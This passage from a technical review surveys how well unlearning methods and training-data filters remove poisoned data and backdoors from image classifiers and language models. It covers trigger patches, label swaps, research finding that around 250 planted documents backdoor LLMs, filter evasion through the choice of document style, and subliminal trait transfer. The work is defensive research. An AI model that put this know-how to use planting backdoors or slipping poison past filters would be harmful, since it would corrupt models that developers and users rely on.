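Li and colleagues found unlearning more effective in the poisoning part of their MUBox comparison, where the developer also has the full list of poisoned examples. To create the backdoor, they stamped a 4 × 4 pixel patch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the dataset, and relabelled them as class zero. Most methods left the attack success rate low and accuracy on clean images high. The reference model's attack success rate is about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to class zero.

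Five methods failed. L-CODEC produced a model that assigned nearly everything to class zero. The other four were entries from the age-guessing competition described earlier, and the best of them still had an attack success rate of 35%. A method that does well on deletion requests evidently does not always remove a backdoor, although poor tuning may again partly explain the failures.

The results were less consistent for flipped labels. In this attack, the researchers swapped labels between fixed pairs of classes, so that some deer were labelled "dog" and some dogs were labelled "deer". A successful method has to restore accuracy on the affected classes and also stop the model from repeating the wrong labels it has memorised. With 2,500 flipped images, L1-sparse unlearning only restored accuracy, while SCRUB and SalUn achieved both goals. With 5,000, L1-sparse balanced the two goals best.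 The two boundary methods left almost all the memorised wrong labels in place.

How well SSD and SCRUB work depends heavily on the poison. Both removed the effect of the patch in MUBox, where the attacker had altered 10% of the data, but failed against targeted poisons that made up 1.5%. Pawelczyk and colleagues noticed the same discrepancy between their SSD results and earlier ones, and attributed it to their attacks being more adversarial.

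A more specific reason is probably that all the images with the patch share one conspicuous feature and one wrong label, so a method that breaks the link between them on the listed images is likely to break it on new images too. The poisoned images in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments keep their correct labels, so making the model fail on them doesn't bring it closer to the reference and may not change its answer on the target. This can't explain everything, because the poisoned film reviews also shared a trigger word and wrong labels, and that backdoor survived.

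### Methods that report success

Several newer methods claim to remove poisons, and the poisons they faced are mostly of the easier kind.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, add spare neurons to the trained model, steer the corrupted examples into them during further training, and then discard those neurons. They tested random wrong labels, swaps between two classes, and a trigger patch as three corruptions of 1,000 images. REM had the best overall score of the methods they compared. But that score averages results from lists of corrupted examples that were between 10% and 100% complete, so it doesn't show how well REM works when every corrupted example is known. The methods could also use up to a quarter of the original number of training passes, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed a tenth.

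Their comparison also includes a case where random corruption is the stricter test. They classify corruptions by *regularity*, or how much the corrupted examples resemble one another. Potion, a method built on SSD, works well on the patch, which has high regularity, but badly damages the model when used to remove random wrong labels. Testing Potion only on patches would miss this failure. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a few weights encode the patch, while memorised errors with nothing in common are spread across the network.

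Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need neither the training data nor a list. The developer makes a small set of new examples with the same corruption and briefly fine-tunes the poisoned model on them, which makes the misbehaviour worse. If θ stands for the poisoned model's parameters and θ′ for the parameters after this step, the repaired model is

θ − α(θ′ − θ),

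where α sets the strength of the correction. For a backdoor, they choose the smallest α at which no more than 1% of the new examples still trigger it.

The method nearly eliminated patch backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. This agrees with the second explanation in one respect, because the correction comes from the poison's own direction. Mozafari and colleagues found that direction to be mostly distinct from what the model learned from clean data. However, the developer has to be able to reproduce the corruption, which is simple for a visible patch but much harder for a targeted poison when nobody knows which image the attacker was targeting.

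*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) also reports removing backdoors. Its poisons were small patches placed at random positions in 5% of the training images. The method first reconstructs the trigger and then unlearns it, so the first stage has nothing to reconstruct if a poison has no trigger.

None of these three papers reports a test on targeted poisons with correct labels or on Gaussian noise, so their successes don't overturn the earlier failures. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still cites Pawelczyk and colleagues as evidence that existing methods fail under adversarial corruption or large-scale poisoning. Pawelczyk and colleagues' results support the claim about adversarial corruption, but they didn't really test large-scale poisoning, since they never poisoned more than 2.5% of the images. Most methods could undo the larger attack in MUBox, which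 used a visible patch.

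## What happens when only some of the poisoned data are found?

Suppose an audit has found only 50 of the 500 altered images in the earlier example. Retraining without those 50 would satisfy a privacy request about them. But if the 450 left in the retain set are enough to teach the model the same backdoor, the retrained model will still have it, and so will a model produced by an approximate method that matches retraining perfectly.

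Goel and colleagues call the harder task *corrective unlearning*. Because they planted the poison themselves, they can train a model without any of the manipulated data and compare each method with it. They measure corrected accuracy, which is accuracy on affected inputs, such as new pictures with the trigger. A good method reaches, say, 90% of the comparison model's corrected accuracy when only a small fraction of the manipulated data has been identified, without losing accuracy on unaffected inputs.

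More compute doesn't solve this problem, because the developer doesn't know which other examples are poisoned. The developer could train a detector on the examples already found, but there may be too few of them. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and Goel and colleagues cite results in learning theory suggesting that a few hundred examples may not be enough to learn to recognise a subtle manipulation.

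### A planted patch and a labelling mix-up

Goel and colleagues tested two manipulations. In the first, they added the white patch described earlier to 1% of the training images. In the second, they relabelled half the cats in CIFAR-10 as dogs and half the dogs as cats, and did the same with maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. Such mix-ups also happen without an attacker, for example when annotators misread their instructions. The swaps covered 10% of CIFAR-10, because smaller numbers had no clear effect on results for new images. For each manipulation, the researchers gave the unlearning methods between 10% and 100% of the altered images, in steps of ten percentage points.

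Retraining had no effect on the patch attack until the developer had found more than about 80% of the poisoned images. Against the label swaps, retraining worked steadily better as the developer found a larger fraction of the poisoned data. SCRUB and fine-tuning, which both train on the retain set, also did poorly against the patch attack when the developer had missed much of the poison.

Some arithmetic suggests why the two manipulations behave so differently. The table shows what remains in the CIFAR-10 retain set.

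| Identified fraction | Patched images left | Share of those labelled class zero | Share of remaining cats labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 250 | 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 100 | 100% | 17% |
| 90% | 50 | 100% | 9% |

Each mislabelled cat that the developer removes makes the remaining cat labels more reliable, because the data also contain correctly labelled cats. Removing patched images doesn't have this effect, because every patched image that remains is labelled "class zero". The link between the patch and the label is as consistent in 100 images as in 500, and the model only has to see enough of them to learn it.

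In a separate run, Goel and colleagues poisoned only 100 images from the start and saw similar trends. A developer who finds 400 of 500 poisoned images therefore still has enough left for the backdoor to work. If c images are enough to plant a backdoor and the attacker planted m, retraining can't remove it until the fraction identified exceeds 1 − c/m. With c = 100, that is 80% for an attack of 500 images and 90% for an attack of 1,000. The 80% figure applies to one patch and one size of attack, and a larger attack or a trigger that is easier to learn would probably raise it.

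Schoepf and colleagues give a similar explanation based on regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples resemble one another. A model can learn a regular pattern from a few leftover examples and apply it to new images. A leftover image with a random wrong label mostly harms the model's answer on that image alone.

### Shrinking the weights that hold the trigger

One method did work with a short list. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which had left much of the trace of Gaussian noise in place even with a complete list, removed the patch after the developer had found only 10% of the poison. For each weight θ<sub>j</sub> in the network, it computes

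r<sub>j</sub> = (sensitivity of the forget-set loss to θ<sub>j</sub>) ÷ (sensitivity of the retain-set loss to θ<sub>j</sub>).

If the ratio r<sub>j</sub> is above a chosen threshold, the method divides the weight θ<sub>j</sub> by a number proportional to r<sub>j</sub>. For example, with a threshold of 100 and a divisor of r<sub>j</sub>/100, a weight with a ratio of 800 shrinks to an eighth of its value, while a weight with a ratio of 90 is unchanged.

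SSD can work with 50 images because all the patched images presumably rely on the same few weights, so any 50 are enough to locate those weights. It also does no further training, so it can't relearn the backdoor from the 450 images still in the retain set. It took under two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining.

Without further training, the damage to the model also goes unrepaired. Accuracy on unaffected images fell by an average of 8.94 points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5% to about 82%, and by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100. The method is sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result, and among those that preserved the most accuracy, only a few removed the backdoor.

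SSD never improved on the untouched model for the label swaps, even with the complete list. Goel and colleagues suspected that no small group of weights was responsible for the confusion, so they compared the ratios r<sub>j</sub> for the two manipulations. The patch produced a few extreme values, some around 800, while the swaps produced none above 200. Many of a model's weights are involved in telling cats from dogs, so shrinking the ones involved in the confusion would also make the model worse at recognizing both animals.

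The patch, a deliberate attack, was easier for SSD to undo than the mix-up, an ordinary labelling fault. An evaluator who tested SSD only on the patch might conclude that a developer needs to find just a tenth of the bad data, which would be badly wrong for the mix-up. With retraining, a partial list helped only with the mix-up, so neither manipulation is the harder test for both methods.

The number of classes also matters. Goel and colleagues repeated the patch experiment on a medical dataset in which the model decides whether a tissue scan shows cancer. SCRUB had done poorly against the patch on CIFAR-10, but here it worked with a short list of known poisoned examples. SCRUB pushes the model away from the wrong label, which leaves only the correct one when there are two classes.

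### Limiting and repairing the damage

Potion, the SSD-based method mentioned in the previous section, is designed to do less damage. It changes a few weights at first, then gradually more, until the model gives the attacker's labels to less than a preset share of the identified poisoned examples. In its developers' tests, the average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

The improvement depends on the attack being small. Mozafari and colleagues applied Potion to a large pretrained image model that they had fine-tuned on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Their list consisted of newly made images with the trigger. With 2% of the training data poisoned, accuracy after Potion was 98.4% and the attack success rate was 0.9%. With 10% poisoned, the attack success rate was 0.5%, but accuracy fell to 10.5%, no better than guessing. Reporting only the attack success rate would have made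 the second result look better than the first.

A developer could try to repair the damage by training on the retain set, but this risks teaching the model the backdoor again. REM, the method that steers corrupted examples into disposable spare neurons, is designed for this situation. During the repair, all the listed examples share one group of spare neurons, while every other training example gets its own random selection. The shared group is meant to become the easiest place for the network to store the trigger, including what it learns from unlisted poison. In a test with half the poison found, the share of poisoned images that the model gave the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10% after five passes of unlearning.

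Schoepf and colleagues averaged results over three corruptions of CIFAR-10 (random wrong labels, a swap between two classes, and a patch) and ten values for the fraction of corrupted images identified. The middle columns of the table give the share of corrupted training images that the model labels correctly and its accuracy on clean test images. The score is the product of these two values in each run, averaged over all the runs.

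| Method | Corrupted images labelled correctly | Clean test accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.1% | 90.7% | 44.5 |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |

Gradient ascent, which did badly in earlier comparisons, beats retraining here, probably because it never trains on the contaminated retain set. But these averages combine very different results for different corruptions. Potion's average accuracy is low because it fails on the less regular corruptions, so the average is a poor guide to how it handles the patch. Gradient ascent also does worse on those corruptions than on the patch. REM's lead is more convincing because Schoepf and colleagues used the same settings throughout, so a developer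 wouldn't need to know the type of corruption in advance.

RELOAD, the method introduced in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also achieved high corrected accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the poison found. It takes one step of gradient ascent, resets selected weights to random values, and then trains on the retain set. The attack used only 100 images, so this was a mild test of whether training on leftover poison brings the backdoor back. RELOAD's choice of weights complicates the explanation of SSD's success. RELOAD resets weights on which the forget set's gradient is relatively *small*, on the theory that training has already fitted them to that data, whereas SSD shrinks weights to which the forget set's loss is unusually sensitive. The two methods may not contradict each other, since they measure sensitivity differently and RELOAD adds further training, but successfully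 removing the patch doesn't prove that a method has correctly located it.

Mozafari and colleagues' own method needs no list, but the developer has to guess the type of corruption correctly. They tried it on a large collection of clothing photographs with real labelling errors. Treating the pattern of errors as unknown, they assumed it was random, and the method raised accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 5.2 for fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. When the researchers had created the label errors themselves and knew their type, the method recovered more accuracy than fine-tuning, on average. This is another case where planted corruption may make a method look more effective than it is on real errors, although other differences between the datasets could also explain the result.

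### Tracing the rest of the poison

A developer who has found only some of the poisoned data can try to find more. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single test image on which the model visibly misbehaves, such as a stop sign that it classifies as a speed limit sign, and does not need any known poisoned training images.

1. Estimate the influence of every training image on the model's wrong answer for the test image.
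2. Give the test image a random label and alter the picture, for example by blurring or rotating it. Estimate all the influences again.
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second. For poisoned training images the influence should fall sharply, because the change has broken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. For clean images it should move little or in no consistent direction.
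4. Repeat with several alterations, and flag the training images whose influence falls below a threshold nearly every time.

The repetition matters because a single alteration can also cause a large fall for some clean images. After flagging images, the developer retrains without them or uses an approximate method.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One used a patch, and another spread a faint pattern over the whole image and changed its label. The third was Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that leaves the labels correct and that Pawelczyk and colleagues had found hard to unlearn. Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, while the next best detectors achieved this in three.

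With a partial list, the faint pattern was much harder to remove than the patch. This fits the arithmetic above, because on CIFAR-100 the pattern needed only 125 poisoned images to work, while the patch needed 350. Li and colleagues recommend testing corrective unlearning on the faint pattern, since the patch is comparatively easy to remove.

The starting point of the search also mattered. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, when the search started from a known poisoned training image instead of the affected test image, it found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100, starting from a training image worked. A developer whose audit has found a few poisoned files therefore can't assume that those files will lead to the others, even with a method that works well when it starts from a visible failure.

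### Which poisoned examples does a developer find?

Goel and colleagues assume that the found examples are a uniform random sample of the poison. They reason that a developer can carefully inspect a random portion of the data, and that the poison in that portion is a random sample of all the poison. This is true if the inspection catches every poisoned image in the portion. If inspectors notice bright patches but overlook faint ones, most of the poisoned images they find will have bright patches, even if the developer randomly chose which files to inspect.

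Automatic detectors also miss some kinds of poisoned images more than others. One detector that Li and colleagues tested looks for unusual spatial frequencies in an image. On CIFAR-10 it found 72% of the images with the patch but only 3% of those with the faint pattern. Suppose an attacker plants 250 images of each kind. At those rates the detector would find about 181 patched images and eight with the pattern, an identified fraction of 38%. A uniform sample of the same size would contain about 95 of each. SSD might locate the weights behind both triggers from the uniform sample, but the detector's list would give it only about eight examples of the faint pattern. A developer who knew only the identified fraction couldn't tell the two lists apart. This is only an illustration, because the detection rates come from separate experiments.

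A biased list can also be better than a random one. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poison, or about 97 of 500 images, but retraining without everything it had flagged reduced the attack success rate to zero. Li and colleagues then put those images back and removed the other 403 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images make the attack succeed, and that Δ-Influence had found those few.

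If so, removing 19% of the poisoned images can be enough to stop the attack while removing 81% can be useless, depending on which images are removed. But the comparison is flawed because only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, so the first retraining also removed roughly 2,800 clean images, while the second removed none. The search had picked those clean images for their connection to the target, so removing them may have helped to stop the attack. Removing only the 97 poisoned images among those flagged would have tested the explanation directly.

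The list of images flagged as poisoned can also include clean ones, called *false positives*. Goel and colleagues gave every method a list without any, and name them as a complication for future work, but real lists can contain many. In CIFAR-10, a detector that clusters the network's internal activations had to flag about 22,500 images, nearly half the dataset, to catch 99% of those with the faint pattern.

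Li and colleagues found that retraining and fine-tuning still worked well when Δ-Influence flagged some clean images by mistake. Most clean images are replaceable, as earlier sections showed, so losing a few thousand of them does little harm. Removing too many can lower accuracy, though. On Imagenette, a set of fewer than 10,000 photographs, accuracy after retraining was 68.7% when a standard influence method flagged about two-fifths of the data to remove a patch, compared with 79.7% for Δ-Influence, which flagged fewer than half as many images.

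SSD and SCRUB removed the poison, but the model lost much more accuracy when the list of images to remove included many clean ones. Both methods try to erase everything on the list, so SSD shrinks weights that clean images need and SCRUB pushes the model away from correct answers. Potion has the same weakness. Tests with contaminated lists have shown that false positives can affect both how much the model is damaged and how well it forgets the poison.

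A developer has to choose the detector's threshold and the removal method together, because the methods need different lists. Retraining needs a list that contains nearly all the poisoned images, but it can tolerate many clean ones. SSD and Potion can work from a short list if the trigger is simple, but nearly every image on it has to be poisoned. Goel and colleagues' experiments varied only how much of the poison was on the list. This favours SSD, because their short lists contained only poisoned images.

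## Does filtering training data work as well on planted text as on ordinary unwanted text?

Filtering can remove most of what a model would learn about an ordinary topic, even if the filter misses a few percent of the relevant documents. It protects much less well against planted text, because the filter may miss a far larger share of planted documents than it missed in testing, and a few hundred missed documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

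### How developers measure a filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a pipeline for keeping knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model.

1. *Keyword screen.* A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topic, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. Documents containing fewer than two of them go straight into the training data. This clears about 92% of web documents.
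2. *Classifier.* A smaller language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, gives each remaining document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unwanted.
3. *Threshold.* The developer drops every document that scores above a chosen value. A threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the documents used in the last stage of training, while a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%.

Developers usually test a filter on labelled documents that they kept out of its training. *Recall* is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of the documents it catches that are unwanted. The keyword screen alone had 98.0% recall and 58% precision on scientific papers and on versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. When the researchers added web pages to the test, precision fell to the 44% mentioned in the first section, and recall rose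 to 98.2%.

That recall figure can't show how many web pages discuss the topic without using the listed terms, which are the pages the keyword screen would miss. The researchers had labelled only web pages that the screen had already flagged, so its recall on those pages was necessarily 100%. Adding 1,027 such pages to the 9,782 unwanted documents already in the test accounts exactly for the rise from 98.0% to 98.2%.

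A classifier that scores well in tests may filter even ordinary documents poorly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes several classifiers built at Anthropic to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on text written by a language model. The best classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 out of 1. But when they added it as a second step in filtering real training data, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about such weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. A smaller classifier with an F1 score of 0.94 worked well on its own. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the generated ones.

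Planted text makes this problem worse, because recall is an average over different kinds of document:

recall = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>,

where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of unwanted documents that are of kind k, and r<sub>k</sub> is the share of that kind that the filter catches. Suppose that 97% of the unwanted documents are technical papers, of which the filter catches 99.9%, and 3% are informal notes, of which it catches 40%. Its recall is then about 98%. But an attacker decides what kind of document to plant. If all the planted documents resemble the informal notes, the filter catches only 40% of them, although nothing about the filter has changed. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that planted data can survive defences that inspect the training data.

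Planted text can also be easier to catch than ordinary unwanted text, if the attacker is careless or the planted behaviour requires strange-looking documents. Whether planted text is easier or harder to catch, recall measured on ordinary documents is a poor guide to how much of it a filter will find.

### How many missed documents are enough?

Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 documents. A filter with 99% recall leaves 100 of them in the training data, and one with 95% recall leaves 500. This four-percentage-point difference in recall may decide whether the attack works.

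Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested numbers in this range in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. Each main run used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, which gave 72 models.

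The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the *perplexity* of the model's text (how unpredictable it is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents determined whether the attack worked, and their share of the data mattered little.

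The table shows how many planted documents would remain at different levels of recall.

| Documents planted | Left at 99% recall | Left at 98% recall | Left at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter with 99% recall would stop this attack, but one with 95% recall would not. At 98%, 200 documents would remain, which is between the largest number that failed and the smallest that worked. As with retraining in the previous section, the developer has to catch a larger share of the poison when the attack is larger. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who edits Wikipedia could control up to 0.27% of a typical training corpus. For the largest model, that would be about 418,000 documents of the size they used, and the filter would need more than 99.9%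 recall to stop the attack.

*Beyond Data Filtering* infers from these results that larger models need more accurate filters. This follows if the number of unwanted documents grows with the training data, as it probably does for ordinary web text. But if an attacker plants 10,000 documents regardless of dataset size, the filter needs the same recall for the smallest and largest models.

Further experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the main result isn't limited to gibberish. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, packing many poisoned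 examples into the same training batch made each of them less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

More complicated behaviours may require more than 250 documents, and the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading systems. Training the German-switching model on more clean text slowly weakened its backdoor. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training.

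The experiment did not include a filter, and an ordinary text-quality filter would probably catch many documents that end in hundreds of random tokens. The experiment therefore shows how many poisoned documents have to reach the model, but an attacker may have to plant many more to get that number past a filter.

### Removing a whole topic

Filtering has worked well on ordinary topics. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models' knowledge related to biological weapons in two ways. In the first, the model picked one of four answers, and the researchers excluded questions that other models could get right from the answer choices alone. In the second, they scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them. Guessing would score about 25% on both.

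| Filter | Choosing among answers | Answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword screen throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword screen, with classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword screen and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All three filters brought the model's scores on the second test close to chance. Scores on the first test remained well above chance, perhaps because the model could still use clues in the answers. General ability barely changed, even though the keyword screen removed a lot of harmless text. The full pipeline used less than 1% as much compute as training.

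Filtering also lasts better than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topic, and the models resisted relearning it more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after training. Beyond Data Filtering compares the two approaches directly on a smaller model, with biology as the removed topic. The model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to the level of an unfiltered model after an unlearning method called RMU, and 85 to 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was.

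The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed topic when the researchers included a passage with the answer in the prompt. This limits how much protection filtering provides, though it doesn't mean the filter failed to remove the knowledge.

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. They found no significant loss in the useful abilities they tested. OpenAI has also said, in a model card quoted by Fortune (2025), that it filters hazardous biological knowledge from pretraining data. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that developers who mention such filtering give few details about what they removed or how well it worked.

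Filtering individual tokens can be much more effective than filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares the two methods for removing medical text. In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, removing documents left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 30 times less compute. Removing tokens left it about as good as one trained with 7,000 times less. The document classifier had the higher F1 score, 0.94 compared with 0.89 for the token classifier, but the scores measure different tasks, so the higher score did not mean a better filter. A document about farming, for instance, may be correctly labelled as non-medical and still contain a sentence about disease.

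The researchers found that filtering is highly sensitive to wrong labels, but that lowering the threshold can make even a poor classifier useful. The filter then removes more medical text, but also more harmless text. This works when the missed documents resemble those the filter already scores fairly highly. Lowering the threshold would help much less with planted documents that score no higher than ordinary text.

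A keyword screen that misses some documents probably still worked so well on biology because the topic consists of many separate facts, and a document about one virus teaches the model little about another. By contrast, almost any Spanish text teaches Spanish. In Beyond Data Filtering, researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. A backdoor is more like Spanish, because every poisoned document teaches the same short rule, as every patched image did in the previous section.

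Beyond Data Filtering proposes SGTM, a method designed to tolerate some unwanted documents going unmarked. The developer reserves a small part of the network, allows documents marked as unwanted to change only that part, and deletes it after training. In the experiment, the unwanted text was Spanish stories, and the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Unmarked Spanish stories also changed mainly the reserved part. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unmarked, the model learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

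This result is promising for ordinary unwanted text, although SGTM slowed learning of the other material by about 5% in a test on Wikipedia. The experiments did not include planted text. The method seems to depend on the missed documents resembling the marked ones, and an attacker has no reason to make planted text resemble them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for propensities, such as a tendency to be rude or to obey harmful requests. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. Backdoors and hidden preferences are closer to propensities than to precise knowledge. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, their good results on biology are weak evidence that filtering will remove backdoors or hidden preferences.

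### Wrong labels

Filters for image datasets often look for wrong labels. The difference between random and systematic errors is easier to see here because the filter relies on a model trained on the same faulty data.

*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a widely used method for finding label errors. A classifier first predicts each example's label without having trained on that example. For each class j, the method computes t<sub>j</sub>, the average probability that the classifier gives to class j on examples labelled j. If an example has a different label but the classifier gives class j a probability of at least t<sub>j</sub>, the method treats the label as a likely error. The method found many labelling problems in ImageNet, Amazon reviews and MNIST, and models trained on the cleaned data performed better.

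This approach works well on random errors. Suppose 10% of the cats in CIFAR-10 have wrong labels, spread evenly over the other nine classes. Only about 1% of cats are labelled "truck", so the classifier still learns to recognize cats, and a cat labelled "truck" stands out.

After the swap of cat and dog labels described in the previous section, the classifier gives each cat roughly a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, so Confident Learning has little basis for choosing between the two labels. The method assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class. The swap fully meets that assumption, so the difficulty comes from how common the errors are.

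A planted patch can be even harder to detect, because a classifier trained on most of the 500 patched images will confidently predict class zero for the rest. That matches the attacker's label, so the method finds no error. Targeted poisons like those Pawelczyk and colleagues used keep their correct labels, so a label check has no error to find. A high detection rate on randomly changed labels therefore provides almost no evidence about how well a method detects planted images.

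Human mistakes follow yet another pattern. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the errors that confident learning found in CIFAR-10 with labels from many human annotators, and found that they did not match well. Some photographs are ambiguous to people but easy for a classifier, and others are the reverse. Evaluators therefore have to test a filter on human errors to know how it handles them.

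Choosing examples that look clean, instead of removing those that look wrong, doesn't solve the problem. *SAGE* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation, Meta-Sift, that tested five ways of selecting clean images from CIFAR-10. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. This could happen if a method favours images that a model learns easily, because a conspicuous trigger can make poisoned images very easy to learn. Comparing the data with a small trusted set is also fragile. In the same evaluation, a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made one detector worse than random.

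### Traits that leave no visible sign

All the filters above look for something in the data, such as a topic or a suspicious label. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful tendencies in the same way.

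Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. A teacher model that favored a particular animal paraphrased sentences that did not mention animals, and other language models scored how faithfully each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The researchers discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or lower and any that contained words related to the animal. Compared with training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, training on the remaining text raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1. The increases for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

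Paraphrases of statements that insulted dolphins, such as a complaint about how ugly they look, still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. A filter that removed every sentence praising dolphins could therefore still miss the text that transmits the preference.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that partly explains this. As described in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), if the student and teacher started from the same model, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher generates, whatever its content, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. But the theorem only concerns the direction of that one step, and doesn't guarantee that a full training run will produce a noticeable preference.

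Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give reasons to think the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments on models with public parameters, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left the instructions out.

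These results mean that subliminal learning is less reliable for an attacker, and less likely to happen by accident, than the first experiment suggested. They don't show how common it is in commercial models. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

A developer who can't find the responsible text by reading could try measuring its influence. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on number sequences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals for each. They scored the data by its estimated influence on the model's tendency to name the animal, then trained new student models on the highest- and lowest-scoring parts.

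The best influence method worked well for dogs in the Qwen2.5-3B model. Training on the top 30% of sequences produced the full effect, and training only on low-scoring sequences left the preference for dogs lower than in the original model. The result for elephants was weaker with the same model and method. In OLMo-3-7B, ranking whole sequences hardly worked except for dogs. Scoring individual tokens was more reliable, and the top 10% of tokens were enough to produce the full effect for dogs. Token filtering has a similar advantage for medical text, where most of a document may also be harmless.

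Another method usually did better at the token level. It looks for *divergence tokens*, places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. But the developer needs those other teachers for comparison. Both methods also require knowing which trait to look for, so a developer who doesn't suspect a preference for dogs would have no reason to compute an influence score for it.

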